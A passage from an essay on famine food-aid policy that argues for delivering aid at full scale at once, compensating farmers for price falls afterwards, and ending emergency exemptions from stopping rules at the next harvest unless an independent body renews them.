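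Testing a delivery to protect local markets can end up harming them. If an agency spends three months testing a delivery meant for the lean season, the food may arrive at harvest, when it does farmers the most damage.

Acting quickly also makes sense because an agency can later compensate farmers for a fall in price, but it cannot undo a death. In the closed district, a fall of 7.5 per cent costs a farmer $15 on each tonne of maize that normally sells for $200. If farmers sell 300 tonnes and eat the rest of their crop, repaying them would cost about $4,500, while the 100 tonnes of aid are worth $20,000. The agency would have to find out who had sold grain and how much, but it could do that after distributing the food.

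In a famine, the agency should start at full scale and begin recording prices the same day. It can still learn by varying the kind of help, as the World Food Programme did in Niger when it gave food at some worksites and cash at others. The stages would apply after the emergency, when each area would have to meet the conditions for aid to continue past the next harvest. An agency that had already run a staged programme in ordinary years would also know how local merchants respond and could expand faster in a crisis.

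American food aid rules already allow the full market analysis to be postponed in an emergency. If emergencies are also exempt from a stopping rule, a sponsor that dislikes the rule could avoid it by calling every shipment an emergency. The exemption should therefore expire at the next harvest unless a body independent of both the sponsor and the planner renews it.
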